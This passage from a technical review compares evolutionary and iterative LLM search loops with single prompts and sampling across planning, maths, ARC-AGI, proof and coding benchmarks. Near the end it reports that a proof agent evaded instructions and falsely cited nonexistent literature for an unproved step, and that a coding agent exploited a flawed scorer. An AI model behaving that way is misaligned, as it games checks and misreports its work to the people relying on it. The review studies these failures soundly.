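4. In later generations, a conversation starts from up to five stored plans, drawn at random with better plans more likely. Jane reviews them all and John writes one new plan. One conversation in six starts without any parents.
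5. Four islands run this process, and each passes copies of its best five plans to the next. Every three generations, the system empties the two weakest islands and refills them with five good plans that the model has picked for being different.
6. The search stops at a valid plan or after ten generations, which is at most 10 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 800 plans.

One printed example shows the kind of mistake this process can repair. The task is to visit five cities in 16 days, with a show in Madrid on days 3 to 7 and a wedding in Santorini between days 7 and 12. The single prompt produced the order Madrid, Santorini, Zurich, Frankfurt, Riga, which takes 19 days and spends two too many in Madrid. Moving Frankfurt to the front fixes every fault the paper lists, and Mind Evolution's answer has exactly that order. (The problem as printed omits the Madrid–Santorini flight that this answer needs.)

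The table shows the share of validation problems each method solved with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the average calls and cost per problem at October 2024 prices. Sequential revision ran ten separate chains of up to 80 revisions, using the same critic and checker.

| Method | TravelPlanner | Trip Planning | Meeting Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 5.6% | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| One prompt to OpenAI's o1-preview | 11.7% ($0.60) | 36.2% ($0.53) | 44.2% ($0.47) |
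| Best-of-N, up to 800 | 55.6% (472 calls, $0.47) | 77.2% (274 calls, $0.10) | 69.4% (444 calls, $0.39) |
| Sequential revision | 82.8% (280 calls, $2.75) | 74.4% (391 calls, $3.23) | 62.0% (484 calls, $2.53) |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6% (174 calls, $0.29) | 96.2% (168 calls, $0.17) | 85.0% (406 calls, $0.52) |

On separate test problems, Mind Evolution solved 95.2%, 94.1% and 83.8%. Using the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on the problems that Flash had failed raised these scores to 99.9%, 99.6% and 98.2%.

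Lee and colleagues gave the methods roughly the same limit on the number of plans, which they describe as controlling for cost, but the costs still differed. On TravelPlanner, Mind Evolution cost less than best-of-N and performed better. On the other two tasks it cost 70% and 33% more, so part of its lead there may come from spending more. Sequential revision was expensive because its prompts were long, at about 127,000 tokens per call on TravelPlanner, compared with about 18,000 for Mind Evolution.

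The best-of-N results also show why a single prompt did so badly. After 800 attempts per problem, 44% of TravelPlanner problems remained unsolved, so the chance of solving one of those in a single attempt is probably below 0.4%. If every problem had the average success rate of 5.6%, 800 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Lee and colleagues suggest that so many remained unsolved because TravelPlanner has unstated rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. The model learns these rules only from the checker's remarks, which are not used in best-of-N. Part of the gap between the loop and a single prompt may therefore come from missing instructions, and a single prompt that stated the rules would probably have narrowed it.

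The ablation on TravelPlanner added the parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Population and islands only | 46.1% |
| Plus the critic | 71.1% |
| Plus task-specific questions for the critic | 76.1% |
| Plus the checker's written remarks | 91.1% |
| Plus the model choosing plans for island resets | 95.6% |

The population alone did worse than best-of-N, which scored 55.6%. Stored plans helped only once the model was also told what was wrong with them. Adding the critic raised the score by 25 percentage points and adding the written remarks raised it by 15, although these gains might differ if the parts were added in another order. With the last step, the loop solved eight more of the 180 problems.

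The evidence for islands is weaker. On Trip Planning problems with ten cities, four islands solved 87.5% and a single population of the same total size solved 77.4%. Those percentages are consistent with a set of about 40 problems, so the difference is roughly four problems and could be due to chance.

A search without a language model could also have used the same checker. In Trip Planning the number of days in each city is fixed, so the order of the cities determines the whole plan. Ten cities have about 3.6 million orders, and an ordinary program could try them all. Lee and colleagues also tested a task that is harder to formalise, writing a poem, story or essay that hides a sequence of numbers as code words. Best-of-N solved 1% of these problems, sequential revision 20% and Mind Evolution 47%, or 87% with help from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

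### What one prompt achieves now

These results are out of date because newer models solve many of the same problems in one call. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave newer models 50 problems per task in each of three runs in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*.

| Task | Mind Evolution, 1.5 Flash | Mind Evolution, 1.5 Flash then Pro | One prompt, Gemini 3 Flash | One prompt, GPT-5.4 |
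|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip Planning | 94.1% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 5.3% |
| Meeting Planning | 83.8% | 98.2% | 84.4% | 85.3% |

One prompt to Gemini 3 Flash now matches the search on Trip Planning. On Meeting Planning, it matches the search with the small model and is about 13 points behind the two-stage version. That gap may be overstated, because a model judge compared each of Gemini 3 Flash's plans with a reference plan and could have rejected a different schedule that meets just as many friends. Mind Evolution's checker counted the meetings directly.

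GPT-5.4's score of 5.3% on Trip Planning is hard to believe, since Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 20.6%. The format of GPT-5.4's answers or the grading may explain the low score, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that model judges are brittle.

They also tested their own loop, in which the model translates a problem into a formal planning language, a conventional planner solves it, and the model repairs the translation up to four times. With Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, it brought no clear gain on Trip Planning or Meeting Planning. On Planbench, a set of longer planning puzzles, the benefit depended on the model. GPT-5.4 alone solved between 7% and 49% of problems, depending on the puzzle type, and the loop raised this to between 90% and 100%. Gemini 3 Flash already solved about 97% with one prompt, and the loop added nothing.

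TravelPlanner was not among their tasks, so the remaining gap there is less certain. *TriFlow* (2025) solved 91.1% of the benchmark's 180 validation problems with GPT-4o, using a staged pipeline with at most eight rounds of repair. It used no population and came close to Mind Evolution's 95.6%, though with a different model. On travel tasks, single prompts can still produce simple mistakes that a few lines of code would catch. In one case from *TravelEval* (2026), a Gemini model reported a total of 2,930 yuan for a trip with a budget of 3,000, but the listed items added up to 5,420. In another, a model asked to reflect on its plan identified that the days ended at an absurd hour but left the times unchanged.

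### Mathematics without a checker

In a mathematics contest, nobody can check an answer without knowing the solution, so a loop has to rely on the model's own judgement. In *Population-Evolve* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), the model first writes 16 solutions. Each later prompt contains the problem and all 16 solutions from the previous round, without their long reasoning, and asks for a new solution. After up to 16 rounds, a majority vote picks the final answer.

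The table shows average accuracy on three sets of contest problems, 120 problems in all, for three small open models. Each method's settings determine its number of calls.

| Method | Calls per problem | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek distilled 8B | Nemotron 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 71.5% | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| Majority vote | 64 | 77.2% | 79.4% | 83.3% |
| One chain of checking and correcting | up to 65 | 77.5% | 79.9% | 87.9% |
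| Model picks among 16 answers, 32 times, then a vote | 48 | 80.4% | 81.3% | 88.2% |
| Population-Evolve | up to 272 | 82.5% | 84.2% | 90.4% |

Population-Evolve beat the vote by 5 to 7 points but used about four times as many calls. Zhang and colleagues say that it usually settles after four to eight rounds, which would still take 80 to 144 calls. They did not run a larger vote. The fourth row is the most useful. There, the model compares finished answers and writes no new ones. This method beat the vote by 2 to 5 points with fewer calls and came within 3 points of Population-Evolve.

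Selection could explain all of Population-Evolve's gain, because at least one of 16 independent answers was right for 88%, 89% and 94% of problems, more than Population-Evolve solved with any of the models. In *Squeeze Evolve*, Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model can build a right answer from wrong ones by showing it four solutions to a contest problem and asking for an improved one. The new answer was right 99% to 100% of the time when all four solutions were right, but when none was, it was right 0% of the time on one contest and 3% to 9% on another.

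Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, gave loops without a checker and independent sampling the same 60 attempts per problem. They tested three loops on mathematics and game problems:

- a model that criticises and revises its own answer;
- a model that summarises its last answer and starts again from the summary;
- the method of *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025), which keeps several answers and writes each new one after reading a few of them.

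On average, 53.8% of runs got stuck within four rounds, reaching a set of similar answers they were unlikely to leave. Rance and colleagues estimate that escaping from these sets when the answers are wrong would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points. Switching between models during a run cut the share of stuck runs by 21 points. Loops that switched models found right answers to 3.3 percentage points more problems than independent sampling did. That figure counts a problem as solved if a right answer appeared at any time, which helps a user only if something can recognise it. The final accuracy of the third loop rose by at least 2.2 points.

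In *SPIRAL* (2026), repeated merging improved more than voting when both drew the same number of parallel samples. But *SPIRAL* trained its model to merge answers, so its result is weak evidence about a search with fixed weights.

### Puzzles that come with examples

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver can check a program against the pairs, but a program that fits all of them can still get the new grid wrong. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe loops that refine an answer to each puzzle as the defining theme of 2025.

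Jeremy Berman's loop, an early success, evolved Python functions and scored 53.6% on the first edition of ARC-AGI in December 2024, as ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* confirms. Two weeks later, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. In 2025, Berman replaced the functions with English instructions, as he describes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. The model Grok-4 writes 30 instructions, and other calls to it apply each one to the example grids to count how many come out right. If none gets every grid right, the loop revises the best five separately. If that also fails, it shows the model the best five together and asks for five new ones.

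This loop scored 79.6% on the first edition, at $8.42 per puzzle. On the harder second edition it scored 29.4%, compared with 16% for the best plain model. Berman does not report what 40 independent instructions would have scored. He found that showing the model several instructions at once did not always help, because prompts with more than two often exceeded the length limit.

Plain models soon overtook the loops on the second edition. ARC Prize reports that at the end of 2025 the best loop scored 54% at $30 per puzzle and the best plain model scored 37.6% at $2.20. The newsletter article *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 77.1% without a loop, at $0.96 per puzzle.

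A loop can still improve a newer model. The search in Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) starts from a program that returns the grid unchanged and runs for at most 16 rounds. It draws parents according to their scores, and a quarter of the prompts ask the model to combine three programs. The feedback marks every wrong cell. Fitting the examples counts for 90% of a program's score, and the rest depends on how simple the code is and whether a model thinks the rule will carry over to the new grid.

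| Model | Alone | With evolution | Cost per puzzle with evolution | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 | 59% |

The weakest model nearly tripled its score, which is the result Imbue emphasises. But the loop fixed a larger share of the strongest model's failures than of the weakest's, perhaps because the strongest model's failures were closer to being right.

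These scores come from the public puzzles, which tend to be easier for AI systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scores 88.1% there, 11 points above the figure in the newsletter. On the first edition, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that scores fell by 10.8% on average between the public and the semi-private puzzles.

The comparison also lacks a run that generates many independent programs and tests them with the same checker. The AB-MCTS tests included such a run, and tree search and independent answers performed similarly on both editions.

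Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, separate the contributions more clearly. They ran DeepSeek V3.2, with its built-in thinking turned off, on 400 public puzzles from the first edition:

| Method | Solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, answer only | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| One prompt, reasoning first | 30.0% | $0.004 |
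| Five descriptions of the pattern, then five programs | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| The same, with new descriptions on request | 67.25% | $0.62 |

The last two methods could submit two answers per puzzle, but this added only about three points to the third method's score. Running each program on the examples and letting the model repair it once added 0.75 points. The number of independent descriptions mattered more on these puzzles than repair did. With only one description, the pipeline never exceeded 45.5%. The final version gained another 9.75 points by letting the program writer request new descriptions when it was stuck, with a list of the ideas it had already ruled out. The third method costs about as much as 60 prompts of the second kind, and Moghe and Chin did not test how 60 such answers would score with the same checker.

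Even on ARC-AGI, a loop may need very little search. Maheswaran and colleagues drew four answers per puzzle from Gemini 3.1 Pro, used a vote where the answers agreed, and asked a model to merge them where they differed. One round of this, without running any code, scored 97.5% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $5.93 per puzzle. According to their paper, at least one of the first answers was right on the same share of puzzles, so the merging step only had to pick out a correct answer.

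### When a loop is worth its cost

The results support using a loop under three conditions. First, there is a checker outside the model. Without one, the loops in these tests mostly chose among answers that independent sampling had already found, and they often got stuck. Second, errors are local, like the misplaced city in the travel plan, so feedback on an error suggests how to fix it. If the whole approach is wrong, as in many ARC-AGI puzzles, fresh attempts are a better use of the compute. Third, a single attempt rarely succeeds. Mind Evolution's largest gain was on the task where a single prompt solved 5.6% of the problems, and its advantage on Trip Planning disappeared once a newer model solved nearly all of them in one call.

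If a checker exists, a program can send one prompt first and start the loop only if the answer fails the check. If one prompt solves a share p of the problems and a loop uses as much compute as L single prompts, the average compute per problem is 1 + (1 − p)L prompts. With L = 200, that is about 190 prompts at p = 5.6% and about 4 at p = 98.4%.

A majority vote over sampled answers is enough when the answers are short enough to compare, no checker exists and the right answer is the most common one. For contest mathematics, asking the model to compare the candidates works better than voting with the same number of calls. Voting does not work for travel plans or programs, because two good ones are rarely identical.

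A single prompt is enough when a current model already solves most cases, or when a better model costs less than a loop around the old one, as happened on ARC-AGI. It is also the sensible starting point for open-ended questions whose answers only a model can judge. On such questions, newer reasoning models were competitive with Co-Scientist while using far less computation.

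## Comparing the loop with simpler searches

When one prompt fails and a checker exists, some kind of search is worth running, but it does not have to be evolutionary. Best-of-N takes a few dozen lines of code. The full loop adds an archive, islands and selection rules, which are justified only if it beats best-of-N on the same budget.

### The conditions of a fair test

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, argue that published comparisons often let the prompt, the model or the problem statement differ between systems, so a gain credited to the search may come from somewhere else. A fair test keeps these things equal:

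1. the model family and the amount of reasoning per call;
2. the prompt, including any expert hints, and the seed program;
3. the scorer, with the same time limit per program on the same kind of machine;
4. the budget, counted in whatever is scarce (dollars if model calls are the main cost, tests if each test costs dollars, hours if there is a deadline);
5. the effort spent on tuning each system's settings.

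They propose two baselines. The first is best-of-N from the problem statement alone. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, works in rounds:

1. Ask for 20 programs from the problem statement alone, and run them all.
2. Ask for 20 more, adding to each prompt three randomly chosen programs that ran successfully in the previous round, with their scores.
3. Repeat step 2 until there have been ten rounds, then start again from nothing.

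Conditioned sampling keeps the generic loop's stored examples but removes selection by score. If it beats independent samples, the model benefits from seeing earlier programs. If the full loop beats conditioned sampling, selecting those programs by score also helps. The test should also include independent refinement, because it did as well as any search in the 600,000-token comparison.

Finally, the comparison needs enough runs. When two equally good methods run n and m times, the first produces the best run with probability n/(n + m). Five runs of a new method therefore have a 14% chance of beating 30 baseline runs by luck, but a 4.8% chance of beating 100. Gupta and colleagues released their runs of the greedy loop, up to 100 for each pairing of model and problem, so that others can compare new systems with them.

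### Nine mathematical bounds

Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve and the two baselines the same short prompt and $20 each on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All three used Gemini 2.5 models. ShinkaEvolve wrote 500 to 800 programs per problem within that budget. Arrows show whether higher or lower values are better. AlphaEvolve's results are included for reference, though its budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

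| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
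| Largest against smallest distance, 16 points ↓ | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| 26 circles ↑ | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Erdős minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |

Independent samples beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling was nearly even with ShinkaEvolve, with four wins, two ties and three losses. Saying that independent samples "matched or beat" ShinkaEvolve on four problems and conditioned sampling did so on six favors these baselines, because it counts every tie for them.

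ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because one run of each of the three methods cost more than $70 per problem. Five runs of each method on all nine problems would have cost about $2,700 at $20 a run. With only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, the table can't rank the methods on any single problem. The evidence does support the weaker claim that ShinkaEvolve's extra components brought no advantage large enough to show in these results. Because the baselines can test many programs at once, they finished in one to three hours, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

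The researchers tuned ShinkaEvolve's settings somewhat for this test because it was not competitive at its defaults. They also tried OpenEvolve, with different models, but it crashed on three problems. OpenEvolve's best score on the 26 circles was 2.541, the same as program A, the plain 5 × 5 grid with one small circle in a gap.

### What the hints contributed

ShinkaEvolve normally comes with a prompt full of advice on packing circles, such as putting larger circles near the centre and smaller ones at the edges, and using a standard optimiser to set the radii once the centres are in place. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a minimal one. It found its published packing in all three runs with the advice and in one run without it.

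Six runs are too few to be sure of this. If the prompts were equally good and two of the six runs failed, both failures would be in the second group by chance one time in five. But in a second experiment, the hints did not transfer to other methods. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, independent samples reached 2.626 and conditioned sampling 2.621, both lower than with the minimal prompt. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to fix mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make, which other methods may not share.

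Independent sampling did succeed when an earlier version of the experiment supplied a different kind of help, code that computes the exact best radii for any given centres. With this code, 1,000 independent samples were enough to find ShinkaEvolve's packing. Once the centres are fixed, the constraints rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ dᵢⱼ and the limits at the walls are all linear in the radii, so a standard solver can find the best radii directly. This leaves the model 52 numbers to search for instead of 78.

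If one system gets such code and another gets only the problem statement, comparing them measures the effect of the code. For the same reason, a system that needed 150 samples with expert hints is not necessarily more efficient than one that needed 1,000 without them.

### Changing the problem instead of the search

The uncertainty inequality shows how much the problem statement can matter. Take a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For a certain class of functions, the product of A(f) and the same quantity for the transform can't fall below some constant C. Any function in the class gives an upper limit on C, so a search tries to make the product small.

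Earlier mathematicians built f from four polynomials and reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept that form, adjusted its three free coefficients and reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to reduce rounding errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then reached 0.3482 for $20. The new form lowered the limit by 0.0039, about twenty times the 0.0002 that AlphaEvolve gained with the old form.

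They also shrank the search space on three other problems. With step functions limited to ten steps, every method got 0.3824 on the Erdős problem, against 0.3809 without the limit. With circles limited to a radius of 0.1, all three methods found the same packing. The reported score of 2.514 is probably a misprint for 2.541, because program A meets the limit and scores 2.541.

These ties are weak evidence that the search methods are equally good. An ordinary optimiser can find the best values for three coefficients, so every search that writes such an optimiser reaches the ceiling. The methods might still differ on a problem where none of them reaches it. But the ties do show that a user who has reached a ceiling should change the form of the answer before trying a better search.

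### Scaffolds against a majority vote

Gideoni and colleagues next compared searches for scaffolds, the programs that direct a model's calls on each question. GPT-4.1 nano answered questions from the AIME mathematics contest, with at most ten calls per question. Each search scored its scaffolds three times on the 30 questions of the 2024 contest, and the researchers tested the winners on the 2025 contest. Independent sampling tried 50 scaffolds, ShinkaEvolve about 60 and an earlier system called ADAS up to 90.

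Independent sampling looked best during the search. On the 2025 contest, every scaffold chosen by a search did worse than a hand-written majority vote over five or ten answers. From the 2024 contest to the 2025 one, the chosen scaffolds lost more than 10 points, while the votes lost about 5. The 2025 questions may be harder, which would explain the votes' loss. The rest of the scaffolds' drop is due to luck, because the searches chose the highest scores on a small test. When the researchers scored the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, the scaffolds' 2024 accuracy also fell, and a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat a run of the independently sampled one 49% of the time.

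The three searches in this test used different models to design the scaffolds, which breaks one of the conditions above. But the important comparison is with the vote, which needs no search.

The researchers then improved the testing instead of the search. They retested the most promising scaffolds on more questions and chose the winner by its "probability of dominance", the chance that one run of it beats one run of each rival. The scaffold with the highest average can still lose most comparisons. If one scaffold always scores 20%, and another scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% the tenth time, the second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine comparisons out of ten. With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as the ten-answer vote. The researchers recommend at least 300 question runs for any final score, or ten passes through this contest.

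### Kaggle competitions and programming contests

The comparison on ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions was with AIDE, a tree search designed for this kind of task. Each method had 24 hours and one graphics card.

| Result on ten competitions | AIDE | Independent samples | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched or beat AIDE | – | 2 | 6 |
| At least the median competitor's score | 8 | 4 | 8 |
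| Bronze medal or better | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Silver medal or better | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Conditioned sampling did about as well as AIDE, since two equal methods would produce a score of six or more out of ten 38% of the time. Independent samples did clearly worse. Almost every first draft failed with an error, because the task descriptions leave out details of the data. Gideoni and colleagues therefore had both baselines show the model its error messages until the program ran. The search needed this written feedback on these tasks but could do without the archive.

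On ALE-Bench Lite, a set of ten programming-contest problems, each method wrote 50 programs. Each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems. If two methods were equally good, a given one would win eight or more only 5% of the time, so this is the study's strongest result against ShinkaEvolve. It agrees with the 600,000-token comparison, where a version of ShinkaEvolve finished slightly below best-of-N. The researchers suggest that small edits waste part of a short budget, and that building each program on the last can lock the search into a poor first idea.

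### AlphaProof Nexus: a loop for proofs

Those budgets are small compared with the hundreds of dollars per problem that Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) spent on open questions in mathematics in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, writes proofs in Lean, a proof checker. An unfinished proof, called a sketch, contains the placeholder `sorry` wherever a step is missing. A theorem counts as proved when Lean accepts a version with no placeholders.

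The team built four agents from two optional parts, AlphaProof (Google's trained prover, which can fill in small steps) and an evolving population of sketches.

| Agent | AlphaProof | Population |
|---|---|---|
| A, basic | no | no |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | yes |
| D, full | yes | yes |

Agent A runs several independent refinement chains. In each chain, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits one sketch, reads Lean's error messages after every edit, and ends each session by writing down what it learned. The next session continues from that sketch.

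Each sketch in the population needs a score, but Lean shows only whether a sketch compiles and whether it is complete. Agents C and D therefore use a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rank seven sketches at a time by how sound the strategy is and how plausible the missing steps are. The system estimates a strength λ for each sketch from many such rankings and converts it to an Elo rating, 1200 + 400 log₁₀ λ, so a sketch ten times as strong rates 400 points higher.

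To choose a parent, the system takes the 64 highest-rated sketches and rescales their ratings to a number q between 0 and 1. It then picks the sketch with the highest value of

q + 0.2 √V / (v + 1),

where v is how often the search has used this sketch and V is the total for all 64. Suppose V = 100. The top sketch, already used nine times, gets 1 + 0.2 × 10/10 = 1.2. The weakest of the 64, never used, gets 0 + 0.2 × 10/1 = 2, so it goes first. After one use its value drops to 1, and the search returns to the leader. Every sketch in the group gets a trial, but a weak one gets few.

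A bad rating here can waste money but can't produce a false theorem, because Lean checks the final proof. Co-Scientist's tournament has no comparable check on its judge.

### Nine solved problems, solved again by the basic agent

Paul Erdős and his collaborators left more than 1,200 catalogued problems, and volunteers have written 353 of the open ones in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on all 353, and it proved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. One of the nine, number 125, had been open since 1996. It concerns sums of two whole numbers, one written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the other with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The question was whether such sums always make up at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N, however large N becomes. The agent proved that they do not. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

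The team then ran all four agents on the nine solved problems. Agent A solved every one, even though the comparison favoured agent D, the full agent, by including only problems that D had already solved. Nobody ran agent A on the other 344 problems, so it might also have solved some that agent D missed.

Agent D was two to five times cheaper than A and B on problems 125 and 138, and about half as cost-efficient on the rest. The population can't explain all of the saving on problem 125, because agent B, which has AlphaProof but no population, was also cheaper there than agent A. On problem 138, A and B cost about the same, so the population is a more likely cause of the saving. The cost estimates for C and D are single points without error bars, and costs vary a lot between runs.

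The choice of model mattered more than any of these differences. Versions of agent A with smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine, and AlphaProof alone also solved none. Tsoukalas and colleagues originally chose the full agent because simple loops did badly on competition problems at the time. They now attribute the basic agent's success to better models and Lean's feedback, and think the full agent's remaining advantage may shrink.

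Even the full agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma that restated the theorem, despite explicit instructions not to. In other sketches it left a step unproved, claiming that the literature had already proved it, when no such result existed.

### A graded score for unfinished proofs

*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) ranks sketches without a model judge, using a score computed from the parts that Lean has accepted. A proved goal scores 1 and an untouched one scores 0. A goal that the model has split into smaller goals scores the average of their scores, and if there are several ways to split it, the best one counts. For example, if a theorem needs three lemmas, and two are proved while the third is split into two parts, one proved and the other untouched, the theorem scores (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.83. The score reaches 1 only when the theorem is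 proved, and it can't fall as the proof grows.

This gives the loop the partial credit it needs without relying on a model to judge the attempt, but the score depends on how the model divides the proof. If it splits the proof into two trivial lemmas and one that contains all the difficulty, proving the trivial two scores 0.67 with almost no progress. Tsoukalas and colleagues found this problem in their sketches.

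With Claude Opus 4.8 on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, Ye and colleagues report these solve rates:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 16 independent proofs | 0% |
| ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls | 35.0% |
| LEAP, which splits goals and shares lemmas | 64.7% |
| ProofEvolve | 71.2% |

Letting the model react to Lean's messages raises the score from 0% to 35%, and the next 30 points come with dividing the proof into parts. ProofEvolve's archive and library of proved results add at most 6.5 more points here, and nothing on a set of combinatorics problems, where LEAP scored 50% and ProofEvolve 49%. The gap was wider on Olympiad-level problems, where ProofEvolve scored 53.3% and LEAP 36.7%. Removing any one of splitting, repair or reuse of earlier results cut the number of Olympiad problems solved from 32 of 60 to between 9 and 14. Ye and colleagues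 did not test ProofEvolve without the archive, so how much the archive contributes by itself is unknown.

### From one long evolution to pure sampling

Pirazzini and Lange (2026), in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, varied the amount of evolution directly. A least-squares problem asks for the vector x that brings Ax as close as possible to b, where the matrix A has many more rows than columns. Scientists solve such problems so often that a faster method for one kind of data can be worth the effort of finding it. Each candidate's score is its speed-up over the seed program. The scorer times the seed again next to every candidate because a busy machine distorts timings.

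The experiment divided a fixed total of 200 programs among k separate ShinkaEvolve runs, with k = 1, 2, 5, 10 or 200. With k = 200, every program is an independent revision of the seed. The experiment used two kinds of matrix, a larger one and a smaller one that is more sensitive to rounding errors.

One long evolution beat pure sampling by about 15% on both tasks. On the smaller matrices, the evolved program ran 1.71 times as fast as the seed, and the best of 200 independent programs ran 1.48 times as fast. The number of restarts mattered more on the larger matrices. On the smaller ones, all the versions that used evolution finished close together, with one run and ten runs slightly ahead. On the larger ones, a single run was best, but two runs of 100 programs did worse than pure sampling and trailed the single run by a factor of 1.23. Nothing in the design explains why two runs should do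 worse than both one run and 200 independent programs, so luck probably accounts for part of these gaps. The evolving runs also used more tokens for the same number of programs, because their prompts were longer.

The prompt mattered more than the restarts. Another set of 200 independent samples started from a textbook solver and a prompt with little guidance, and on both tasks none of them scored higher than that solver.

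An ordinary optimiser also came close to matching the evolved program after 200 rounds of automatic tuning, using a list of settings that the researchers had drawn up with expert knowledge. Tuning the evolved program's own settings made it 1.11 times as fast as before. On particle-physics data with a million rows, the discovered method took 20.7 seconds and the best standard method took 41.4. A search costs about $10 and takes about three hours, and according to Pirazzini and Lange the user recovers that after roughly 500 to 70,000 solutions, depending on the problem and the method being replaced. Lange also helped develop ShinkaEvolve, which makes its modest lead over sampling more believable.

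### A coding agent that runs its own search

If no fixed rule wins everywhere, the model could choose the rule as it goes. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, let a coding agent such as Claude Code do this. It works as follows:

1. The agent queries a database of every earlier idea and program, with scores and parent links.
2. It runs experiments of its own, and writes tools for them if necessary.
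3. It submits a program. A separate server scores it and replies with the score and the number of submissions left.
4. When progress stops or the context grows expensive, the agent records a lesson and ends the session. A new one starts with an empty context and the same database.

Agents can apply familiar selection rules with single database queries, and according to the logs they used several. They retrieved the best program under each idea, as MAP-Elites would, and searched for ideas with few attempts and a good best score. On a task where one family of methods filled the top of the ranking, an agent searched for the best result outside that family.

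The clearest comparison at equal spending uses a task that Anthropic once gave to job applicants, who had to make a small program run in fewer cycles on a simulated processor. All systems used Claude Opus 5. CORAL is an earlier system that also has coding agents run the search. The table shows cycles, so lower is better.

| Run and budget | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
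|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, $25 | 1,248 | 1,344 | 1,225 | 1,257 | 1,016 |
| First run, $118 | 1,174 | 1,156 | 1,098 | 1,148 | 960 |
| Second run, $118 | 1,190 | 1,652 | 1,139 | 1,151 | 1,010 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any rival did with $118. ShinkaEvolve's two runs differ by almost 500 cycles, more than the gap between most of the systems, so a single run is again weak evidence for ranking them. In all five past AtCoder programming contests tested, also at equal spending, AgentDiscover's programs would have come first and both agent systems beat OpenEvolve and EvoX.

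The main tables report single runs, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues repeated nine tasks two or three times. AgentDiscover had the best average on all nine, and on five of them its worst run beat every rival's best run. This is much stronger evidence than most of these systems have.

On eleven mathematical and systems tasks, AgentDiscover led on seven and tied on four, with each method limited to 100 submitted programs. That limit favours AgentDiscover's agent, which tests ideas privately before submitting, while a fixed loop submits every program it writes. The comparisons on the contests and the processor task avoid this problem by counting dollars spent instead of submissions.

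None of these tests includes independent samples, conditioned sampling or plain refinement. They show that OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX leave much of the model's ability unused, which agrees with the results of Gideoni and colleagues, but they can't show that the database causes the improvement. In a replay of eight sessions, the agent needed about 30% fewer model calls to read its history from the database than from plain files, but the replay measured only the calls made up to the first submission. A coding agent with a folder of notes might get most of the gain.

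An agent with this much freedom also finds flaws in the scorer more easily. On a signal-filtering task, AgentDiscover scored 0.926 with the original scorer, which allowed cheating, and 0.795 after the researchers corrected it.

### Which tasks separate the methods

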